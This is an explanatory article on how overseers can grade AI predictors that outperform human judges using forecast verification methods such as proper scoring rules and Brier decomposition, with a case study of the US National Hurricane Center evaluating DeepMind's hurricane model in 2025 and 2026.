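# Overseeing AI Predictors That Outperform Their Evaluators When Outcomes Arrive Late or Are Only Probabilistic

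## The problem and the basic tools of forecast verification

Forecast verification is the systematic comparison of forecasts with what later happened. Meteorologists have studied it since at least 1884 (McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues, *Extreme Weather Bench*, 2026). Most of its tools come from weather services, which issue forecasts every day and soon learn how each one turned out. The tools apply equally to any narrow predictor, meaning a system that predicts one kind of thing, such as storm tracks or cancers. An overseer is the person or body, such as a hospital, bank regulator or emergency manager, that decides whether and how far to rely on such a system.

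Overseeing a predictor becomes difficult when it is better than every available judge. A senior forecaster can usefully correct a junior colleague's storm track forecast. But if a machine's forecasts have been more accurate than hers for years, she is probably wrong when she disagrees with it. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) illustrates this with chess. Anyone who knows the rules can see which side won a game, but no human can reliably tell which of a top engine's moves were mistakes.

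Chess also suggests a solution, which is to grade predictors by observing outcomes, since this is usually far easier than predicting them. A clerk with a rain gauge can grade the best meteorologist in the world. But the grade measures the meteorologist's whole record, so it is little help in deciding whether to believe tomorrow's forecast.

Scalable oversight is AI researchers' term for the wider problem of how weaker judges can supervise stronger systems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) takes its definitions of the term from a 2016 paper about stretching limited human oversight and a 2022 paper about supervising systems that may outperform people at the task. Most proposals try to strengthen the judge. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists adversarial protocols, written principles that partly replace human judgment, and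 supervision of each reasoning step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds debate between capable systems and extra computing power for the overseer, but warns that these might not scale to superhuman systems. Forecast verification instead checks predictions against events, so it doesn't need a stronger judge. Events can also be used for training. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes a forecasting model that learned from how real-world questions resolved and beat a much larger model of the same generation. This training didn't require a supervisor who could forecast better than the model, but it works only where questions resolve.

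### Three troubles with outcomes

Outcomes are rarely as clear as a chess result. They can arrive late, each is a single draw from the possible outcomes, and the record of them contains errors. It is a mistake to group these problems together as "uncertain ground truth", as people often do, because fixing one does not fix the others.

When outcomes arrive late, a predictor's track record is short and out of date. A prediction of cancer within five years takes up to five years to grade, and by then the developer may well have replaced the model that made it. Early results are also skewed. After one year, the only settled cases are those in which a cancer has appeared, so no prediction of "no cancer" can yet be confirmed. Some outcomes are never observed at all. Fluri and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a suspect will reoffend. If the court jails the suspect, that decision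 prevents anyone from finding out, however long they wait.

If a forecaster gives a flood a 30% chance and the flood comes, the forecast may still have been exactly right. The World Meteorological Organization's WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, which maintains a guide to the field, says that a single probability forecast is generally difficult to verify and that verifiers use a set of them instead. That set may need to be large. Suppose every event in a series truly has a 30% chance, one forecaster always says 30%, and a rival always says 50%. The rival scores better whenever the event happens, which is 30% of the time. Under the Brier score (the squared-error score whose formula comes below), the accurate forecaster leads by 0.04 per event on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.18. It takes around 84 independent events for the average lead to be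 two standard errors above zero. If the true chance is 1% and the rival says 2%, it takes nearly 1,600. More data solve this problem if the events repeat and are close to independent. The outcomes for a thousand houses in one flood are so closely linked that they count as nearer to one event than to a thousand.

Errors in the record are the problem that people most often dismiss. The Joint Working Group acknowledges that verifiers usually ignore them, and says this is acceptable when the record's errors are much smaller than the forecast's. That condition stops holding as predictors become good. Suppose the record's errors have a variance of 1 and are independent of the predictor's errors. If the predictor's errors have a variance of 9, the record's errors account for a tenth of the measured error variance. Once the predictor's error variance falls to 1, they account for half.

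Noise in the record also favours vague forecasts, as *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) explains. In a simple case from Naveau and Bessac's *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models* (2018), the truth varies around a mean with standard deviation $\sigma_0$, and the measuring instrument adds noise with standard deviation $\omega$. The forecast that scores best against the noisy record has variance $\sigma_0^2+\omega^2$. If temperature truly varies by 2 degrees and the thermometer's error is 1 degree, a forecaster who correctly states a spread of 2 scores worse than one who states 2.24. Collecting more of the same data only makes the overseer more confident in the wrong ranking. In 2017, Christopher Ferro proposed a corrected score whose average equals what the true values would have given. Naveau and Bessac's version has the same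 average with less scatter. Both need a model of the record's errors, which an overseer may not have.

Systematic errors in the reference data can be worse than random noise. McGovern and colleagues point out that most global AI weather models learn rainfall from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that does not directly use rain measurements and often differs widely from rain gauge readings. A model trained on ERA5 and then evaluated against it scores better for reproducing ERA5's errors.

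### Scores that make honesty the best policy

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau was worried about something else. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that forecasters could find themselves "hedging" or "playing the system", because it is often easier to work out what a scoring scheme rewards than what the weather will do. His remedy applies to forecasts that come as probabilities. In its modern form for yes-or-no events, the Brier score over $N$ forecasts is

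$$\text{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the stated probability and $y_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. (Brier's original summed over both "rain" and "no rain", so his figures are twice the modern ones.)

To see why this defeats hedging, take a forecaster who believes the chance is $p$ but announces $q$. The score she should expect is

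$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

She cannot change the second term. The first is smallest when $q=p$, so she does best by saying what she thinks. A score with this property is a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the general definition. Write $S(P,Q)$ for the average score from announcing the forecast $P$ when outcomes really follow $Q$. With lower scores better (they use the opposite sign), the rule is proper if

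$$S(Q,Q)\le S(P,Q)\quad\text{for all }P\text{ and }Q,$$

and strictly proper if equality holds only when $P=Q$.

Many reasonable-looking scores fail this test. If the absolute error $|p_i-y_i|$ replaces the squared error, a forecaster who believes the probability is 30% has an expected penalty of 0.42 for reporting 30% but only 0.30 for reporting 0%. This matters even when nobody is trying to cheat. An overseer who uses this score to choose between two models will tend to pick the one whose probabilities are too close to 0% or 100%, and a developer who trains on it will produce such a model.

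A raw Brier score means little alone. An event that happens 1% of the time gives a score of 0.0099 to someone who always says 1%, which looks superb and involves no forecasting. Hence the skill score, which compares the forecaster with a baseline, some simple reference forecast such as the historical average:

$$\text{SS}=\frac{S_{\text{forecast}}-S_{\text{baseline}}}{S_{\text{perfect}}-S_{\text{baseline}}}.$$

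When a perfect score is 0, as with the Brier score, skill is $1-S_{\text{forecast}}/S_{\text{baseline}}$. A skill of 1 means the forecast is perfect, 0 means it is no better than the baseline, and a negative value means it is worse.

Skill depends heavily on the choice of baseline, which is why the US hurricane agency maintains purpose-built ones. If it rains on 10% of days in one town and 50% in another, a forecaster who states those figures every day has an average Brier score of 0.17. Forecasting the pooled average of 30% for both towns scores 0.21. Against that baseline, the forecaster has a skill of 0.19 despite knowing nothing about any particular day's weather. Gneiting and Raftery show that skill scores are also generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper, though for the Brier skill score the gain from hedging shrinks as independent forecasts accumulate. The Joint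 Working Group adds that the Brier skill score is unstable in small samples, and that rarer events need larger ones.

### Ten forecasts by hand

Take ten days, three of them wet. A first forecaster says 30% every day. Her Brier score is

$$\frac{3\times0.7^2+7\times0.3^2}{10}=0.21.$$

A second forecaster says 10% on five days, all of which stay dry, and 60% on the other five, three of which are wet. His score is

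$$\frac{5\times0.1^2+3\times0.4^2+2\times0.6^2}{10}=0.125,$$

a skill of 0.40 over the first. Brier's own example also had ten rain forecasts and three wet days. His forecasts scored 0.19 on the doubled scale, where a constant 30% scores 0.42.

The first forecaster has nonetheless done nothing wrong by one popular standard. She said 30%, and it rained on 30% of days. Calibration is this agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies:

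$$\Pr(y=1\mid p)=p\quad\text{for every stated }p.$$

A forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain as her forecast every day is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless, because her forecast is the same on wet days and dry ones. Brier recognized in 1950 that matching the observed frequencies is not enough, because usefulness also depends on how often the forecaster gives high or low probabilities.

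In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to separate the two qualities. Group the forecasts by stated probability. Let $n_k$ be the number of times the forecaster said $p_k$, $\bar y_k$ the frequency of the event on those occasions, and $\bar y$ its overall frequency. Then

$$\text{BS}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(p_k-\bar y_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

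Reliability is a penalty for miscalibration, so despite its name, a lower value is better. Resolution is the credit for sorting occasions into groups that differ in how often the event happens. Uncertainty depends only on the events and equals the score of someone who always states the overall frequency. Suppose a third forecaster sorts the days exactly as the second does but says 0% and 100% instead of 10% and 60%.

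| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 10% or 60% | 0.005 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.125 | 0.40 |
| 0% or 100% | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The overconfident man knows as much as his colleague but loses nearly all of his skill by overstating his certainty. An overseer with a long enough record could repair his forecasts by reading each "100%" as 60%. Relabelling can't help the woman who always says 30%, because her forecasts contain no information about which days differ. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) separates calibration from information in the same way, by comparing the actual score with the score of the same forecasts after recalibration, and then comparing that score with the score of the constant average. Overconfidence has long been a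 known problem. In a series of 85 rain forecasts that Brier tabulated, it rained on only half of the occasions when the forecasters had given a probability of 80% or more.

Ten days are far too few to establish any of this about a real forecaster, and even a few hundred leave a lot of uncertainty. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, simulated events whose true chance was equally likely to be 5%, 15% and so on up to 55%. The simulated forecaster stated the exact chance every time, except that it said 100% when the chance was 55%. This error gives a reliability penalty of 0.034, which is larger than the resolution of 0.029, so a constant forecast of 30% would have scored better. Siegert then estimated both terms from batches of 250 forecasts. The usual formulas overestimated both by about a tenth on average, and the estimated penalty varied between batches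 with a standard deviation of about 0.012, more than a third of its true size. A correction removed much of the bias but did not reduce the scatter. An overseer with a single batch could not have said with any confidence whether this forecaster was better than a constant 30%.

Good calibration alone doesn't show that a forecaster knows anything about the events being forecast. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) recounts a result by the economists Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra, who showed how a charlatan who knows nothing about the weather can produce forecasts that are always calibrated. One response is to test several forecasters on the same events and check each one's calibration separately for every combination of forecasts the group gives. If one of them is well informed, an ignorant forecaster can pass only in a narrow class of cases.

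Another response is to make the forecaster risk money. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, analyse a contract in which the forecaster takes a fee, names an outcome that will not happen, and pays a penalty if it does. With a fee of 9, a penalty of 20 and two possible outcomes, someone who sees even odds and cannot learn more has an expected penalty of 10, which exceeds the fee, so they should refuse. In their example, an expert can run a pilot study that cuts the chance of paying from 1/2 to 3/8. Her expected penalty is then 7.5, so she should accept if the study costs less than 1.5. The contract does not turn away every charlatan, since an ignorant person who happens to feel sure will still sign, and Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract can. The idea is still useful to an overseer buying a predictor, because a vendor who can learn more before committing can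 accept terms that a bluffer who sees even odds would decline.

### Forecasts of a quantity

Many predictors give a range of values, such as a wind speed or a loss in a bank's portfolio, instead of the chance of a single event. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, extends the Brier score to these. Let $F(z)$ be the forecast probability that the quantity turns out no larger than $z$, and let $x$ be the value that occurs. Then

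$$\text{CRPS}(F,x)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{z\ge x\}\bigr)^2dz=E|X-x|-\tfrac12E|X-X'|,$$

where $\mathbf 1\{z\ge x\}$ is 1 when $z$ is at least $x$ and 0 otherwise, and $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. The integral asks the yes-or-no question "will it be at most $z$?" at every threshold $z$ and adds up the Brier scores. The second form is easier to use by hand. Suppose a forecast gives equal chances to a storm surge of 2 metres and one of 4, and the surge is 3 metres. Both draws miss by 1 metre, so the first term is 1. Two independent draws differ by 2 metres half the time, so the second is 0.5, and the CRPS is 0.5 metres.

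Gneiting and Raftery note that the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is in the same units as the quantity being forecast and reduces to the absolute error when the forecast is a single value. An overseer can therefore compare probabilistic and single-value systems on the same scale. The CRPS is proper, and it too can be split into miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty. Gneiting and Raftery describe the goal of forecasting as making the forecast distribution as narrow as possible while keeping it calibrated. For an ensemble, a set of forecasts for the same time whose differences express uncertainty, a common check on calibration is the spread-skill ratio, which divides the stated uncertainty by the actual error.

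### What "good" means

All these scores measure how well forecasts match events, which is only one thing people want from a forecast. *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) distinguishes three ways a forecast can be good. Consistency is the match between a forecast and the forecaster's own judgment. Quality is the match between forecasts and observations. Value is the benefit decision makers get from using the forecasts.

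Consistency is the hardest for an outsider to check because it depends on the forecaster's private judgment. A proper scoring rule removes the reason to report a forecast that differs from that judgment, but it does not show whether the forecaster did so anyway. For software, it is not obvious what would count as the private judgment. McGovern and colleagues use "consistency" partly in another sense, to mean steady behaviour over time, and recommend scores that match what the developers want the model to do.

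A forecast's quality and its value differ more often than people expect. The Joint Working Group's example of high quality with little value is a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season. Its example of the reverse is a model that correctly predicts scattered thunderstorms in a region but puts each one in the wrong place. The model does very badly on most standard scores, but a forecaster writing the public warning may find it very helpful.

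The ten-day rain example shows how much a forecast's value depends on the user. Suppose that protecting a building site costs 1 and that rain on an unprotected site costs 5. Protection is then worthwhile whenever the chance of rain exceeds 1/5. With the constant 30% forecast, the builder protects on all ten days and pays 10. With either of the other two forecasters, she protects on five days and pays 5, so the overconfident forecaster is as useful to her as the calibrated one. If protection instead costs 3.5, the threshold rises to 70%. The constant and calibrated forecasts both lead her never to protect, and the three wet days cost her 15. The overconfident forecaster's "100%" leads her to protect on five days, which costs 17.5. She would do better with the constant forecast, even though his skill score is still positive.

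Gneiting and Raftery describe a result that every well-behaved proper score for yes-or-no events is an average over users with different ratios of cost to loss. The Brier score weights all ratios from 0 to 1 equally, while scores for rare extremes weight them unevenly. An overseer who knows the threshold at which she will act should also calculate the costs at that threshold, since the average over all users can be good even when she loses.

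## Hurricane forecasts: an AI model that beats the agency grading it

The US National Hurricane Center issues the official forecasts for tropical storms and hurricanes in the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific. After each season, it grades those forecasts and the computer models its forecasters consult. In 2025, one of these models, from Google DeepMind, predicted storm paths better than the official forecasts at most lead times. The agency must now decide how much to rely on it.

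### How the agency grades a forecast

Every six hours during a storm, the forecasters publish the expected position of its centre and its wind speed at eight lead times, from 12 to 120 hours. *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) explains how the agency checks these forecasts. It compares them with the "best track", a record of each storm's position and strength that the agency compiles after the storm has ended.

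The compilers of the best track use their judgment to smooth out wobbles too brief for a six-hourly record, so the track can place a hurricane 5 to 10 miles or more from where its eye clearly was at that moment. This hardly matters for two-day forecasts, where the official forecast misses by about 50 nautical miles on average (a nautical mile is 1.85 km). But at 12 hours the average error is only 20 nautical miles, and the smoothing accounts for a noticeable part of it.

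Two rules determine which forecasts count. If the forecasters issue a special advisory between the scheduled ones, the original forecast stays in the record, so they can't improve their grade by replacing it. And a forecast counts only if the best track shows a tropical or subtropical cyclone both when the forecast began and at the time it was for. Under this second rule, a forecaster who predicts that a storm will last five days isn't penalized for the last two if it falls apart after three.

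Track error is the distance between the forecast position and the best-track position. Intensity error is the absolute difference in wind speed. Some years' storms are harder to forecast than others, so the agency also calculates skill against a baseline, as a percentage:

$$\text{skill (\%)}=100\times\frac{e_b-e_f}{e_b},$$

where $e_b$ is the baseline's error and $e_f$ the forecast's. For tracks the baseline is CLIPER5, a "climatology and persistence" model. It works from the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms, and it uses no information about the current state of the atmosphere. In the 2025 Atlantic season CLIPER5's average error two days ahead was 190.6 nautical miles and the official forecast's was 53.4. The skill was therefore 100 × (190.6 − 53.4) / 190.6, or 72%.

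Intensity forecasts from the same season show why the adjustment is worth making. The official two-day forecasts missed by 13.7 knots on average, 37% more than over the previous five years, but the storms had also become harder to forecast. The error of the intensity baseline, a similar model called Decay-SHIFOR5, rose by 40%, and official skill rose slightly, from 39% to 41%.

Critics have argued that these baselines measure difficulty poorly and that the agency should use a blend of models instead, at least when it judges its forecasters. Cangialosi and colleagues respond by citing an unpublished agency study of 1990 to 2009, in which CLIPER5's yearly errors explained 67% of the variance in yearly official track errors one day ahead, 40% at three days and 23% at five. These results support the baseline fairly well for one-day forecasts but only weakly for five-day forecasts. Cangialosi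 and colleagues also concede that the baseline is less useful for a single storm.

Forecasters can't use a model run that finishes after their deadline. The forecast cycle that starts at 12:00 UTC ends with a public forecast at 15:00, but the main American global model, the GFS, doesn't finish its 12:00 run until about 16:00. The agency instead takes the 06:00 run and shifts it so that its predicted position for 12:00 matches the storm's actual position. If the run put the storm 20 miles too far west, the agency moves the predicted track east. When it compares models, the agency grades the shifted version because that is what a forecaster could have used.

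The agency also compares models only on identical sets of forecasts. DeepMind's model was unavailable for the first two Atlantic storms of 2025, so the comparison excludes those storms entirely. The official two-day error was 53.4 nautical miles over the whole season, but 49.2 over the 135 forecasts in the comparison. DeepMind's error on those forecasts was 41.4, a lead of 16%. Comparing it with the whole-season figure would have inflated the lead to 22%.

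DeepMind's paper, *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026), also compares models on identical samples, and a referee objected to this in the published reviews. If a model often fails to produce a storm at all, those cases drop out of the comparison, which favours "cautious" systems that miss many storms but do well on the few they predict. The referee asked for each system's hit rate as well. The hurricane agency limits the problem by including only models that were available at least two-thirds of the time.

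Under a 1993 law on government performance, the agency has public targets for its average Atlantic errors two days ahead. The National Hurricane Center says the 48-hour forecast is often important to emergency managers. In 2025 the agency narrowly missed its track target of 52 nautical miles. It badly missed its intensity target of 10 knots, despite above-average skill that year. The targets use raw error, so the agency can miss them because the weather was hard to predict. It warns that a year's average error has sometimes differed from the long-term trend by nearly 50%, and that one year's result is a poor guide to the next.

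### DeepMind's first season

The average error of official Atlantic track forecasts in 2025 rose from 20 nautical miles at 12 hours ahead to 162 at 120 hours. The table gives the errors that Cangialosi and colleagues report on identical samples, in nautical miles.

| Lead time | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
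| 12 hours | 20.4 | 19.6 | 18.0 | 18.3 |
| 24 hours | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 hours | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 hours | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 hours | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 hours | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

Cangialosi and colleagues say that DeepMind's model "slightly outperformed" the official Atlantic forecasts from 12 to 72 hours. Whether the lead is slight depends on the measure. Three days ahead, the model's skill over CLIPER5 was 77% and the official forecast's was 72%, but the model's error was 18% smaller. Critics of CLIPER5 as a baseline have a point here, because it is now so easy to beat that all the good systems get similar scores against it. Measured against HCCA, a blend that weights models by their past performance and corrects their biases, the official two-day Atlantic forecasts had a skill of 6% and DeepMind's had 21%.

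In the eastern Pacific, the model was clearly more accurate than the official forecasts from 48 hours onward, by 27% at four days. The official forecasts there were the most accurate on record at every lead time from 24 to 120 hours, so the model's advantage was not due to a bad year for the forecasters.

The size of the lead also depends on the comparison forecast. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) puts the gain at a full day, with three-day forecasts as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. That estimate comes from 2023 and 2024 storms that had already happened. The 2025 season was a prospective test, and the table allows a rough check. DeepMind's three-day Atlantic error was 66.5 nautical miles. The physics-based model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts had about the same error at 49 hours, so the gain over that model was close to the claimed day. The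 official forecast reached that error at about 63 hours, so the gain over human forecasters was about nine hours.

These averages come from fewer independent cases than the counts suggest. The Atlantic comparison contains 59 five-day forecasts, but they cover at most 11 named storms, and forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm share most of their error. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* reports that Hurricane Melissa alone raised the GFS's Atlantic errors by roughly 20 to 30% at four to seven days. One more storm could easily have reversed the near-tie between DeepMind and the official forecast at five days. The wide lead at 24 to 72 hours is harder to attribute to luck, though the agency's table includes no significance test.

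Cangialosi and Martinez, who are listed first on the verification report, also co-wrote DeepMind's paper, so the graders are not entirely independent. This is less worrying than it would be in most fields, because the scoring is arithmetic on recorded forecasts, and the National Hurricane Center posts the error of each official forecast since 1970 for anyone to check. The best track involves judgment, but both sides' forecasts are scored against the same one.

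### The 2026 season

The agency's statistics usually appear by January or February of the following year, so all error figures for 2026 are still preliminary. The main ones come from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the agency and another co-author of DeepMind's paper. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports his results up to 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific combined. DeepMind's track errors were smaller than the official ones, by as much as 30% at five days. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that the model was still ahead in both oceans in mid-October.

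The 30% figure probably reflects the Pacific more than the Atlantic. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counts ten named Atlantic storms and one hurricane, compared with 14 and seven in an average season. According to WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026), the hurricane did not arrive until 7 October, while the eastern Pacific had 20 named storms and 10 hurricanes. DeepMind's long-range lead in 2025 was also in the Pacific. Its five-day Atlantic forecasts that year were slightly worse than the official ones, and a pooled average from a quiet Atlantic season is weak evidence of whether that has changed.

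The one Atlantic hurricane, Isaias, drew national attention to the AI models. It came ashore near Destin, Florida, on 9 October as a Category 2 storm. The physics-based models had favoured a weaker, slower storm landing farther west, towards Louisiana or Mississippi, while the AI models predicted an earlier landfall farther east. Lowry reports that HurriLab, a weather technology company, found that DeepMind's ensemble predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours three days ahead. The European and American physics-based ensembles predicted landfall at least a day too late.

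HurriLab's main measure was the fair energy score, which extends the CRPS from a single quantity to a position on a map by replacing absolute differences with distances. The score also corrects for the number of forecasts in each ensemble. DeepMind's models came first, the European and American AI ensembles second, and the physics-based ensembles third by a wide margin. HurriLab's founder, Wallace Hogsett, was the hurricane agency's top science officer and is another co-author of the DeepMind paper, so a fully independent analysis would be useful.

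Isaias is also weaker evidence than the number of forecasts suggests. One group of models repeatedly leaned east and the other west, and the storm went east, so the dozens of forecasts together are closer to a single independent test. The case is persuasive mainly because it agrees with the larger record.

The official forecast moved east too, but not as far. On the morning of 7 October, two days before landfall, the official track still lay west of both DeepMind's average and HCCA, according to EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026). But the agency's director, Michael Brennan, told Meszaros (*How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, 2026) that DeepMind's model predicted the storm's strength less accurately than the agency's blended forecast did.

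### Good on tracks, poor on strength

A model can forecast a storm's path very well and still be useless at forecasting its strength. The European Centre has an AI model as well as its physics-based one. Local 10 reports that in 2025 the AI model's track errors across the Atlantic and Pacific were smaller than the official forecast's. But its intensity forecasts had no skill. An overseer who saw only the track scores would have ranked it with DeepMind's model.

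Local 10 attributes much of the problem to the training data. The European model was trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that is too coarse to show a hurricane's narrow core. Its training also rewarded small average errors, which favours forecasts of weak storms. For example, if a core with 100-knot winds is equally likely to lie over either of two neighbouring map squares, and the other square will have 40-knot winds, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 70 knots in both, although neither square can have 70-knot winds. DeepMind avoided much of this problem by also training its model on the recorded positions and wind speeds of nearly 5,000 historical storms.

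Weak intensity forecasts are common among AI models. *TCBench* (2026), a benchmark that compares AI and physics-based models on storms from 2023, found that AI models forecast tracks skilfully but needed extra processing or special training to produce realistic intensities. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, August 2026) presented a remedy for the European model. Local 10 says that it cut the intensity error to a third in tests on 2025 storms. Those storms were already over, so the correction still needs to be tested on a season of live forecasts.

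DeepMind's record on intensity is mixed. In the 2025 Atlantic season, it was more accurate than the official forecast at 36, 48 and 60 hours, equally accurate at 72, and less accurate at the other four lead times. In the eastern Pacific, it was less accurate at all eight. Local 10 reported that in early September 2026 DeepMind did about as well as the official forecast, while HCCA did best.

### Storms that strengthen suddenly

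The most dangerous intensity errors come from rapid intensification, which the agency defines as a rise in a storm's maximum winds of at least 30 knots in 24 hours. People may go to bed expecting a tropical storm and wake to a major hurricane. In the Atlantic in 2025 such cases made up about 10% of all forecasts, an unusually high share. Simple accuracy is a poor measure of forecasts for an event this uncommon, so the agency uses the critical success index:

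$$\text{CSI}=\frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits}+\text{misses}+\text{false alarms}}.$$

The critical success index (CSI) is the number of hits divided by the total number of hits, misses and false alarms. A hit is a case of rapid intensification that the forecaster predicted, a miss is a case she did not predict, and a false alarm is a prediction of rapid intensification that did not occur. The index runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. It excludes the many occasions when nobody expected rapid intensification and none occurred. If rapid intensification occurs in ten of 100 forecasts, a forecaster who never predicts it is right 90% of the time but has a CSI of 0. A forecaster who predicts it eight times and is right five times has five hits, five misses and three false alarms. Her accuracy is only slightly higher, at 92%, but her CSI is 5/13, or 0.38.

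Over 2023 to 2025 the official forecasts had a higher CSI than the models the agency compared them with, in both oceans, and correctly predicted a larger share of the real cases. This is the best evidence that human forecasters still add something to forecasts of storm strength, but it is weaker evidence about DeepMind's model than it appears. The agency began using AI models only in the middle of 2025, after most of the period covered. The sample also includes only storms that intensified rapidly at some point. Forecasters would therefore not be penalised for wrongly predicting rapid intensification in a storm that never underwent it, which favours whoever predicts it most readily.

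Local 10 reports separate Brier skill scores for DeepMind's ensemble on rapid intensification in 2025. The ensemble was the best of the probability models two to three days ahead but did poorly at shorter range. Forecasters may have their greatest advantage at short range because they can see aircraft and satellite observations of the storm as it changes.

Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025 as a Category 5 storm, shows how hard it is to divide credit between forecasters and an AI model they consult. Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* reports that DeepMind's model had the best track forecasts, comparable to or slightly better than the official ones. On intensity, the official forecasts beat every model up to 96 hours ahead. Five days before landfall, when Melissa was a 40-knot tropical storm, the agency predicted a Category 4 hurricane. Google DeepMind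 says its model helped the agency make that forecast. Both accounts can be true, because the forecasters had seen the model's output. Their success is therefore partly the model's, but nobody tested how well they would have done without it.

### Why the agency gives up some accuracy

Dan Brown, the agency's operations chief, says in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that individual models can "wildly flip" their predictions from one run to the next. The official forecast changes more gradually. From 2023 to 2025, it was steadier at four and five days than any of the five models and blends in the agency's comparison. One of those blends was about as accurate as the official forecast in the Atlantic, and its Pacific counterpart was as accurate or slightly more accurate, though both were less steady.

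A forecaster can smooth out some of the jump between model runs without losing accuracy, because part of every jump is noise. Suppose two successive runs predict a storm's position along a coastline, and their errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 50 nautical miles for the older run and 40 for the newer. The best forecast moves 61% of the way from the old position to the new one, and its error has a standard deviation of 31 nautical miles. This forecast is steadier and more accurate than simply adopting the new run. But if the forecaster moves only a fifth of the way, the standard deviation is 41, which is worse than the new run alone. Real runs share much of their error, so the gain from caution is smaller than in this example and disappears at a lower level of caution.

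The agency knowingly goes past that point. According to Local 10, it accepts some loss of accuracy because costly decisions, such as large evacuations, depend on each forecast. A county that orders an evacuation, cancels it and orders it again may do worse than one that acted on a slightly less accurate forecast that did not change. This is Murphy's distinction between the quality of a forecast and its value. The agency's practice is also in some tension with what he called consistency, because a forecaster who thinks the track has shifted by 60 miles but publishes a shift of 30 is not reporting what she believes.

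For Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to the westernmost Hawaiian islands in September 2026, DeepMind's model had by far the smallest track errors but at first swung back and forth, while the official track moved steadily east. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner and with steadier timing. But excessive caution could also produce a track that moves the same way at every update. If forecasters use all their information each time, nobody should be able to predict the direction of their next revision. One storm is not enough to show whether the agency was too slow, but an outsider could check hundreds of past revisions to see whether eastward shifts tend to follow eastward shifts.

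There is no measure of how much a steady forecast helps the people who use it. Cangialosi and colleagues plot track error against run-to-run change, which shows how much the official forecast jumps but not whether anyone made a better decision because of its steadiness. The argument for continuity is plausible, but it was easier to accept when the official forecast was also the most accurate. If the model's lead at five days really is near 30%, the agency is asking the public to give up much more accuracy for continuity. Not all of that gap comes from smoothing, and no published figure separates out the share that does.

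### What is left for the forecaster

Brown says that the specialist "becomes more important than ever", because an algorithm that shows a track probability does not examine live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure. Brennan stresses the need to turn a forecast into information about hazards that people can act on. These are good reasons to keep forecasters, but not to let them change the forecast track.

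Forecasters could consult DeepMind's model for much of 2025, although Cangialosi and colleagues note that output from some AI models did not always arrive in time for routine use. When the official track differed from DeepMind's, the official error at three days in the Atlantic was about 15 nautical miles larger on average. Some of those departures may still have improved the forecast, but a forecaster who overrules the model on track now needs a specific reason, such as an aircraft fix showing that the storm's centre has re-formed somewhere else. If forecasters recorded those reasons along with the model's track and their own, the agency could learn within a few seasons which kinds of override help.

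For 2026 the agency added DeepMind's model to some of the blends that its forecasters use. Blending helps when the models' errors differ, because the errors partly cancel, and it protects against a sudden failure by any one model. But a blend can also be less accurate than the best model alone. The change also makes future grades harder to interpret. As the official forecast draws more on DeepMind's output, the gap between them will shrink, and a smaller gap will no longer show that the forecasters would do well without the model.

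Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros that forecasters are "a little uncomfortable" because they can't say why the model is right. Google DeepMind calls it an open research question how a model with a 28-kilometre grid predicts intensity so well. Evaluators can grade the model by outcomes without an explanation, but an explanation would give them some warning of the conditions in which it is likely to fail. A track record can reveal those conditions only after the model has failed in them a few times.

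### What makes this case easy

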